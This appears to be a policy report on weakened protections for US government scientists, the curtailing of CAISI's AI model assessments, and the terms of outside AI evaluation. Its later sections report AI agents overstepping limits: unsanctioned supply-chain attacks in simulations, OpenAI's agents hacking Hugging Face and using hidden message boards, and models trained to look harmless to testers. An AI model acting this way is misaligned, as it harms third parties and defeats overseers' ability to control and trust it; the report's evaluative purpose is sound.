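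The board still cannot decide many of its cases. With only two members, it loses its quorum whenever one of them withdraws from a case, for example because of a conflict of interest. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that this had happened in about 40% of workers' appeals against administrative judges' decisions. FedSmith's *What Federal Employees Need to Know as MSPB Recusals Undermine Review Process* (2026) describes the result as denial without review, which leaves the judge's decision standing. An employee who won before the judge therefore keeps the win, and one who lost can still go to a federal appeals court. Filling the third seat, which Harris held, would solve most of the problem.

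Bednar (2026), a law professor, called the board "a shell of its former self" in *The Merit Systems Protection Board's Independence Is Dead*. The figures on recusals show that the board often fails to decide, not that it favours the government. The worry about its independence comes from the dismissal of Harris, because the remaining members know they could lose their jobs for ruling against the administration.

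### A new category for officials who influence policy

In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management issued a rule for Schedule Policy/Career, a category of career officials whose work influences policy. Agencies must still hire these officials on merit but can dismiss them at will, and the officials cannot appeal their dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Trump first tried to create the category in October 2020, as Schedule F, but Biden cancelled it.

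The personnel agency OPM (2026) argued that this would let agencies quickly remove people who perform badly, break rules or intentionally subvert the president's directives. In the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the order that moved the first employees on 3 June 2026, Trump cited evidence that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could remove a seriously poor performer. If those figures are right, dismissal procedures may well need to be faster. But the new rule also takes retaliation complaints away from an outside investigator, which isn't necessary to speed up dismissals.

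OPM director Scott Kupor said the change did not interfere with whistleblower protections, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*. Retaliation is still forbidden, but the employing agency enforces the ban, as OPM (2026) acknowledged when it announced the rule. Defense One (2026) reported that complaints go to the agency's general counsel. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that the statute that lets the Special Counsel act on retaliation excludes policy-influencing positions. A scientist moved into this category would therefore have to ask the agency's own lawyers to find that the agency had retaliated.

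The category includes scientists. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) analysed the 229-page list of affected jobs and found epidemiologists, health scientists and physicians at the CDC. *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists from civil servants* (Vergano, 2026) also found toxicologists. The list covers more than 4,800 positions, some held by several people. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that up to 816 of the affected workers, about a tenth of the total, support federal science, according to *How the return of the spoils system could reshape U.S. federal science* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). Bednar cautioned that not everyone whose job title is on the list has necessarily been moved into the category.

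The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) reports that the affected jobs at NIST include senior policy advisers, and it does not mention any AI testers. About 97% of the positions are at or above the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, so a junior tester is less likely to be in the category than the managers who choose the research questions and approve the reports. Still, a manager who can lose a job overnight has a good reason to stop a report that might annoy the commerce secretary, even if the tester who wrote it is safe.

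OPM had originally estimated that about 50,000 positions would qualify. An administration official said there were no current plans to add more, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. Bednar suspected that the administration had started with senior managers to win a favourable court ruling, which would make it easier to add other staff later. He may be right, but the list would also be smaller if officials had simply decided that 50,000 was too many.

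Unions and campaign groups are challenging the category in court. They dispute whether jobs such as procurement or disease research have a "policy-determining" or "policy-making" character, as the statute requires, and argue that employees cannot lose established job protection without a hearing. The administration had the president, rather than OPM, move the positions, which may make the decision harder to challenge because the ordinary law on agency decisions does not apply to the president. No court had made a final ruling in these lawsuits when Trump issued the June order.

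*Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the administration was also planning to make all federal workers sign an agreement not to share "confidential" information. Such an agreement cannot override the 2012 whistleblower law, but the word "confidential" might still keep a nervous employee silent.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, although the law allowed commissioners to be removed only for cause. Congress had relied on such clauses for decades because the Supreme Court had upheld removal protection for FTC commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by 6 votes to 3.

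Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that anyone else who uses that power must answer to the president and be removable by the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the FTC powers that the Court considered executive, including issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in the government's name. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the founders had disagreed about it.

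The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but members of dozens of similar bodies have probably lost their protection. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) gives as examples the agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and dangerous products. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, upholding its governors' protection from removal in a separate case the same day and citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition". It did not decide what happens to specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court.

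In a petition to the Supreme Court, Harris argued that the FTC dispute would not settle whether Congress may protect members of a body that judges cases but does not make policy (Law360, *Removed MSPB Member Seeks U.S. High Court Review Of ‘Adjudicatory Body’ Removals*, 2026). The board decides disputes between the government and its own staff, so it has less power over private companies than the FTC. But the Court treated the FTC's in-house judging as executive power, which makes her argument difficult.

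The Court did not decide whether Congress may still protect lower-ranking officials or ordinary civil servants. Most scientists are employees without significant government authority, and the reasoning in *Slaughter* does not obviously extend to them. But OPM had already argued that some civil service protections unlawfully limit the president's power over officials who make policy. The ruling strengthens that argument, and the Congressional Research Service lists civil service job protection among the questions the ruling may have reopened.

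Congress can still control an agency in other ways, such as requiring Senate approval of its leaders, setting a quorum, or requiring a larger majority for decisions. But a quorum requirement can also stop an agency from acting, as federal employees found when the Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum and could not decide their appeals.

### Scientists and statisticians at other agencies

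EPA had a separate Office of Research and Development, whose scientists studied pollution and chemicals independently of the staff who wrote regulations. In July 2025 EPA announced that it would close the office and put some of its work in a smaller one under the agency's head, Lee Zeldin. He argued that this would save money and bring science closer to the agency's decisions. The main objection is that scientists may find it harder to report a result that undermines a rule when they work closer to the people writing it.

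The legal protection came from the rules for large layoffs. Unions had persuaded a judge to block layoffs at EPA and many other agencies, but on 8 July the Supreme Court let the planning continue without deciding whether any particular plan was lawful. Congress later rejected the administration's proposal to cut EPA's budget by more than half, but the research office stayed closed. According to a headline in the AIP newsletter, Democrats were still criticising the office's replacement at a hearing in June 2026.

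EPA staff had also published a "declaration of dissent" in June 2025, accusing Zeldin of ignoring science and politicising the agency. EPA put about 140 signers on leave, and later dismissed some and suspended others without pay. It said it had zero tolerance for employees who undermined the administration's agenda. It also objected to signers using their official titles. A group of the dismissed employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board in December on First Amendment grounds.

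The dismissed employees have a stronger case than Richard Ceballos had in 2006, because writing the letter was not part of their duties. A judge could still decide that publicly attacking the head of the agency disrupted its work. The dismissals could discourage other scientists long before any ruling, especially since the board may be unable to issue one.

The nearly 400 people writing the next National Climate Assessment had even less protection. In April 2025 the administration dismissed them all by email, saying it was reconsidering the report's scope. Most were unpaid volunteers from outside the government, so civil service law did not protect them. Supporters of the assessment instead cited the Global Change Research Act of 1990, which requires one at least every four years.

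Courts can enforce that duty. In 2007 a federal judge ordered the Bush administration to produce an overdue assessment. But the latest assessment came out in November 2023, so the next is not due until November 2027. The act also does not specify who must write it, so the administration could meet the deadline with authors it prefers. Two scientific societies invited researchers to publish their work in journals instead, which preserved some of the science but not the report's official status. Democrats in Congress protested but could not reinstate the authors.

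The administration had already chosen its own authors elsewhere. In July 2025 the Energy Department published a climate report by five researchers who doubted mainstream warnings. Campaign groups sued, and in January 2026 a judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. The groups had to show only that the department had not followed the procedure, and did not have to prove anything about the science or the officials' motives.

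Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labour statistics, on 1 August 2025, hours after her bureau reported weak job growth in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. He claimed, without evidence, that the figures were rigged. Revisions are normal because many employers reply late to the survey. William Beach, whom Trump had chosen for the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. He explained that the commissioner does not calculate the figures and does not see them until they are final.

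McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the statute lets the president remove a commissioner sooner without giving a reason, so she had no removal protection to enforce. Several Republican senators questioned the dismissal, and the Senate was a more useful check than the courts. Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau from a conservative think tank, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination when too few Republicans would support it. In January 2026, Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau.

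The bureau also announces the dates of its monthly reports long in advance, so people would notice the same morning if an official withheld a bad figure. CAISI lacks this protection, so nobody outside it would know if a test result were late.

In 2026 Trump removed the members of the National Science Board, which advises the president and Congress and sets policy for the National Science Foundation. The foundation pays for much of the country's university research. Board members serve staggered six-year terms so that no president can quickly replace them all, but the law does not list grounds for removing them. In a 2023 case about another advisory council, a federal appeals court held that a fixed term alone does not prevent removal. Democrats in Congress objected to the 2026 removals, but the president did not need Congress's consent. *Slaughter* makes courts less likely to infer a protection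 that Congress did not write into the law.

### What a CAISI scientist could still use

A CAISI scientist's options depend mainly on whether the job is in the new category. The table assumes a career employee who has finished probation.

| Problem | Ordinary career scientist | Scientist in Schedule Policy/Career |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for alleged poor performance | Notice, then an appeal to the board | No required notice and no appeal to the board |
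| Punishment for reporting wrongdoing | Complaint to the Special Counsel, then the board | Complaint to the agency's own lawyers |
| An official changes a finding | Complaint to a political appointee | Complaint to a political appointee |

The whistleblower law is still the best protection for an ordinary tester. Neither the science order nor *Slaughter* repealed it, and a tester who can show a specific danger to the public could still win their job back. But the case would begin with the Special Counsel, whom the president can probably now dismiss at will, and could end before a board that often fails to reach a decision. A tester still on probation has few grounds for appealing a dismissal directly to the board, but can still complain of retaliation to the Special Counsel.

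Under *Garcetti*, the First Amendment does not protect the evaluation itself, though it may protect what the tester says as a private citizen. The tester could cite the science order to argue for publishing the evaluation, but a political appointee would decide whether to accept that argument.

To get a blocked finding examined, the tester could also approach the Commerce Department's inspector general, whose office investigated the Dorian statement. That office has been less secure since January 2025, when Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at other agencies. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

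Federal employees can also take information to Congress. They have had a legal right to do so since 1912, and a committee can hold a hearing or publish what it learns. Going to a newspaper is riskier for a CAISI tester than for a climate scientist, because much of the tester's evidence comes from companies' confidential models, and a federal employee who reveals trade secrets without legal authority can be prosecuted.

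## The halt to CAISI's public reports in 2026

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. That year CAISI also lost two directors, got a new name and came under closer White House control. The government publicly confirmed some of these events, but the only evidence for others comes from anonymous sources.

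| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns loses the post of CAISI director after four days | Unnamed officials; a congressman repeats it in a signed letter |
| 5 May | The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Official announcement, since deleted |
| By 11 May | The announcement disappears | Reuters checked the website; only unnamed sources report a White House order to delete it |
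| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on testing advanced models | Official record |
| By 9 June | White House officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
| 17 and 23 July | CAISI publishes assessments of two Chinese models | Official record |
| 20 July | News of Chris Fall's resignation as director | Press reports; a congressman's letter names his temporary successor |
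| Autumn | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Official record |
| 12 October | Report of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House | An unnamed White House official |
| 8 November | Report that CAISSI officials now answer informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

### A four-day director and a deleted announcement

The White House abruptly asked Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign, and some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Hindustan Times' reprint of the Journal's article. In an August letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna was still asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the removal. Khanna is the senior Democrat on that committee, which deals with competition between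 the United States and the Chinese Communist Party.

Burns had just left a company, and the administration could reasonably have worried that he might favour it when testing its models, though whoever appointed him presumably knew where he had worked. He had no time to produce a finding, so his removal can hardly have been a punishment for one. If the sources are right about the motive, later directors had reason to think their jobs depended on how the White House felt about a particular company.

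On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI new models to test for security flaws before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page with the announcement had been removed by the following Monday. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's website, and neither the department nor the White House immediately commented. The Journal's sources blamed White House officials, who were still completing an executive order on AI. The deletion doesn't show that the companies withdrew from the agreements.

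UK AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on the same day. That post was still in UK AISI's list in late October, after the announcement of Microsoft's arrangement with the American government had disappeared from the official website.

### The June order and the instruction to stop

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave much of the work on dangerous models to security officials. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican (Senator Budd's office, 2026), the Treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. These three officials would also decide which models were advanced enough to count as "covered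 frontier models", and the NSA director would decide when to share the test results with developers and researchers.

Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Within a week, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. Hindustan Times attributes both the complaint and the instruction to people familiar with the matter. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together. Her printed statement neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

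The press accounts do not quote a written order, so it is unclear whether the halt covered every assessment or only those on cyberattacks.

CAISI continued its internal testing. The Journal's sources said so in June, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July analysis, reported the same, citing two unnamed people. CAISI's own dates support these accounts. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report, and CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July, so staff must have tested it after the instruction to stop publishing.

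The government was meanwhile making major decisions about models without publishing its evidence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately verify its users' nationality reliably, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. Five Democratic senators complained in a letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), that the department had not disclosed the security concern behind the order. They added that the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a limited trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations.

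CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic technology days before the shutdown, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. A published summary, even if released after Anthropic fixed the weakness, could have helped outsiders judge whether the shutdown was proportionate.

### Two reports on Chinese models in July

CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, nine days after finishing it. On 23 July it released a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The halt was therefore partial or temporary. On its pages about the two assessments, NIST does not explain whether officials had lifted the instruction, made exceptions to it or never meant it to cover Chinese models.

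Fall, who had replaced Burns, left between the two releases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, described his departure as a resignation. Khanna's letter also calls it a resignation in one passage, but in another it cites public reporting that the White House had ousted him. Without an explanation from Fall or the White House, his departure is weak evidence of pressure. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of CAISI.

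According to CAISI (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. The full report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. But the model answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused during 10 tasks in which it had to build working attacks on known software flaws.

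Five weeks after the reported halt, CAISI also published scores for how well leading American models could attack software, for comparison with GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI had tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do.

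Khanna was more concerned that the GLM-5.2 report, unlike CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, has no section on Chinese government propaganda. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to publish such results "as appropriate". In his letter of 13 August, Khanna accused CAISI of refusing to publish them. He asked Lutnick to explain the reported halt and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

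His complaint about the gap is fair, but the published report does not establish a "refusal". CAISI may have run the tests and withheld the results, or it may have stopped running them. The words "as appropriate" also allow officials not to publish. Evidence of Chinese propaganda would have helped American companies, so the omission does not fit the idea that officials hid only bad news about those companies. Officials who cared mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons may have dropped the subject.

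### Kimi K3 and the value of a second publisher

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before that deadline, early enough to help people decide whether to use the model.

In the main test, Kimi K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of 10 attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In the ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in an average of 20 of 41 tasks. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from trying either kind of attack.

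The testers acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, so a real company would usually be harder to break into. They also acknowledged that the estimate of Kimi K3's overall skill at cyberattacks was less certain than the estimates for other models because it relied on a single set of tasks.

NIST published the assessment on its website under both institutes' names, and UK AISI posted it too, so Britain was not releasing something that Washington had blocked. Still, joint work makes a finding harder to suppress. If White House officials had stopped CAISI from publishing, UK AISI would still have had the results, and the White House would have had to persuade the British government to withhold them too. However, UK AISI might have needed American consent to publish alone, depending on the terms of the institutes' cooperation.

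Having a second institute publish results also provides a check on accuracy. In July UK AISI published its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found that they were as skilled at cyberattacks as closed models (ones users cannot download) released four to seven months earlier. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. The two institutes used different tests and reached compatible results. If officials had substantially altered one set of results, the two would have disagreed, and someone would have had to explain why.

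Publication also lets readers catch small inconsistencies. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives the model's ExploitBench score as 21.4%, but the Kimi K3 assessment gives it as 24%. A different setup might explain the gap, which is too small to affect the conclusions, but nobody outside the government could have asked about it if both reports had stayed internal.

UK AISI also regularly publishes on American models. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack compromises software or services that the intended target relies on. UK AISI also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, even though the disclosure could embarrass it.

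NIST's list of CAISI's work up to May 2026 includes no evaluation devoted to a leading American model since the joint tests with Britain in late 2024, so the public was already getting few reports of that kind before the June instruction. The instruction probably did more harm by preventing future reports, because the American models CAISI could have assessed were becoming much better at cyberattacks.

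### Closer to the White House

In September Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and by mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its stated tasks are much the same as those Lutnick set in 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities and assessments of American and foreign systems, but mentions no duty to publish the results.

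On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names its other leaders, who come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI.

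Eight days later the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A Reuters summary carried by CNA did not name the officials. A senior Commerce Department official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. This account rests on one unnamed official, but if it is right, the White House was involved in running CAISI around the time of Burns's removal, well before the June order.

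AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former government officials who said that by November CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP does not identify the office, and it is unclear whether this is the October plan in another form. With a formal transfer, Congress and the public would at least know which official had authority over a report. An informal arrangement makes it harder to find out who asked for a change or a delay.

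CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models in July, after the reported halt, so AP's report that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The centre had apparently published no more assessments by early November, and the last one in NIST's news list is of Kimi K3. It continued to publish guidance, and the same list includes guidance that CAISSI issued after the renaming on how to prepare for incidents while training and testing AI systems.

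### The security case for withholding results

Some findings about AI models are dangerous to publish. Suppose CAISI learned that an unreleased American model could find serious flaws in the software that controls power stations. A hostile government would learn from a public report which model to steal, and attackers might learn of the flaws before anyone had fixed them. Even a score alone could be sensitive when combined with other information. A civilian tester may not know what intelligence agencies have learned about a foreign government's plans. The best reason for giving the NSA director power over release is that an official with access to both the test results and the intelligence may be better placed to decide.

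Secrecy can also protect the tests. If developers know the tasks, they can train a model to do well on them, or to look harmless, without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Foreign governments could study published methods to learn what American testers cannot detect.

The government also reasonably wanted a single process. In early June several agencies were about to write a new framework for advanced models. A company might have treated a public CAISI score as the government's verdict and then received a different one from the NSA a month later. Pausing publication for a few weeks while the agencies agreed on common rules would have been a sensible precaution.

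Closeness to the White House could make CAISI's findings matter more. If a private briefing led the president to act, it could protect more people than a public report he didn't read. CAISI's staff have no legal power over companies, and they seem to have had little influence over the decision to restrict Fable and Mythos. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the centre's leaders closer to the officials who make decisions on AI. Some people told AP that the change could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is a small fraction of its British counterpart's.

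These arguments justify withholding some details and briefing officials early, but not an open-ended halt to a whole class of reports. CAISI's July assessments gave scores for cyberattacks without publishing usable attack code. The officials who allowed that must have thought at least some results were safe to release.

The need for a common process also became a weaker reason for the pause as time passed. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the framework required by the June order was still unreleased on 6 October. The pause lasts until officials finish a task that has no public deadline, so they can extend the pause for as long as they like.

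UK AISI publishes unflattering results about American models, even though its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI and the institute works with Britain's cybersecurity agency. This weakens the argument that an institute close to government can't publish its findings. CAISI could likewise brief the White House first and later publish a version that is safe to release.

### The objections to the halt

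Outside scientists cannot correct assessments that CAISI does not publish, and they cannot easily learn about its work from the companies' own reports. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI, but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, or the companies may have left its findings out. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell which, or judge how good the testing was.

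Critics also worry that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. AP's sources described a new reporting arrangement, but so far none of the press accounts or congressional letters identifies a CAISI result that an official changed. The halt to publication is documented, although the evidence for the White House instruction comes from unnamed people.

The fear is still reasonable, because an alteration would now be harder to discover. Investigators could trace Philip Cooney's edits by comparing drafts with the published climate reports. If a CAISI report never leaves the government, outsiders have no published version to compare with drafts, and the officials who wanted a change might be the only readers who could notice it.

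Withholding the reports is not a straightforward case of suppression, because officials reportedly stopped a whole class of reports before anyone could know what most of them would find. A general pause on security grounds could apply equally to welcome and unwelcome results. By contrast, the ARIA red-teaming report was already finished when NIST decided not to release it.

The July releases make that defence harder to accept. Both reports, which may have been exceptions to the halt, assessed Chinese models and found that the best American models did better at cyberattacks. One innocent explanation is that reports on unreleased American models are more likely to contain trade secrets. The public could check this if CAISI listed the titles and completion dates of its unpublished assessments, with a reason for withholding each one.

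The five Democratic senators objected for a different reason in their letter of 3 August. They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but warned that "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" standards would make companies and allied countries less willing to rely on American models. Customers who could lose access overnight might choose Chinese models instead. The senators asked the administration to publish its standards, explain how a company could challenge a decision, and clarify the roles of CAISI and independent experts.

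If the standard were fully public, a developer could try to keep a model's score just below the threshold for restrictions. But the government could publish the types of danger it considers and the appeal procedure without revealing the test questions. The senators also suggested a classified annex for the most sensitive parts of the administration's answer.

OpenAI also supported CAISI, and just before the halt became public it had called for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing and had relationships with leading companies. OpenAI had a commercial reason to favour CAISI, since security agencies might delay a new model and CAISI has no power to do so. Still, OpenAI's call to strengthen a centre that tests its own models suggests that it did not see the testing as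 mainly a threat.

Budd's support is harder to explain by partisanship, because he was asking officials of his own party to change course. He wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, several weeks before Congress first asked questions, according to AP. He valued CAISI's reports partly because they had exposed security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them. He also accepted that the NSA had an important role and that adversaries might try to steal or sabotage American AI.

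Budd therefore asked the White House to allow publication only "to the extent possible". Under that request, officials could keep dangerous material secret but would have to consider each report separately, so a harmless finding would not stay unpublished just because another report was too sensitive.

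## Outside evaluators and the terms on which companies admit them, 2023 to 2026

Private evaluators do not answer to the White House, but they need a developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model. The developer also decides how long they may use it and which of their questions to answer. Because CAISI publishes so little about American models, much of what the public learns about them from outsiders depends on this permission.

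The companies' safety policies let the companies decide whether to allow outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which provide for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for it "when available and feasible". At a workshop on outside testing held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton, Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP.

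METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, has published a good deal about the terms on which companies give it access. In 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. METR warned that it could not reliably judge the launch version without testing that version and training it further. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* repeats the warning and adds that METR had no formal arrangement with any company to guarantee it access.

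METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, dated from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that anyone can download. The list includes no report on an American model that METR tested without the developer's involvement, though this may simply be because METR prefers the deeper access that comes with cooperation.

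### Money and access

METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. It also receives funding from UK AISI and a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, whose shares may give them the same interest in a good result as their employer.

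Refusing fees makes it harder for METR to hire. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR needs people who understand the newest research, so it competes for staff with companies that can pay far more. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, and it used about $400,000 worth in six days during one investigation at OpenAI. Free usage doesn't pay anyone's salary, so it is less tempting than a fee, but a company can withdraw it at any time.

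Testers also need information that only the company has, such as whether it trained a model in a way that makes the model's written reasoning look harmless. Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" about such matters. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. Outside testers can seldom verify such answers, so their confidence depends partly on the company's honesty.

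The terms on which METR could publish have varied.

| Engagement | What METR saw | The company's power over the public report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's checklist answers | Review and approval |
| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | The companies' best internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI | No approval, but each company could remove its own non-public information |
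| Hugging Face investigation, July to August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts of AI agents at work, a message archive and interviews with nine researchers | OpenAI could remove non-public information, except the general scope and terms |

### What companies could cut, and what METR left out

OpenAI's review of the GPT-5 report led to several cuts. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that these removed some details and wording of the checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said that no cut affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that review was reasonable for a public report that nobody intended as formal oversight. His account is specific enough to be credible, though readers cannot compare the published report with the uncut version. In November 2025 METR disclosed that its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max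 had also needed approval from OpenAI's legal staff, who can check for trade secrets, and from its communications staff, whose job is to protect the company's reputation.

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave up the right to approve a joint study of whether their internal AI agents could start running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them hard to stop.

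METR also described how its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the report. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it objected only to redactions that it considered serious. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary caution, but METR also avoided comparisons without anyone ordering it to, which is as hard to defend as when Google DeepMind reportedly withheld them.

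Any participant could also leave the pilot without public disclosure before it had approved the release of its information. The report names four companies, but a fifth could have joined, disliked what METR was finding and left without readers knowing. METR presumably allowed this because some companies would otherwise have refused to take part. METR also tells only the researchers directly involved which developers it is working with, and they use codenames for unreleased models, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). This secrecy protects launch plans, but a company that cancels a test can expect it too.

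### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit AI safety organisation, to investigate. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and published their findings on 26 August.

OpenAI set the boundaries of METR's investigation of its agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July and answers seven agreed questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR read date from that period. The two sides agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in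 had spread, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but those events were also outside the investigation's boundaries.

Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly generous. It had planned for two days of work but invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. By the last visit, the researchers had a much broader set, covering most of the agents that had used the main message board. A company that wanted only a quick endorsement would probably have stopped after the first visit.

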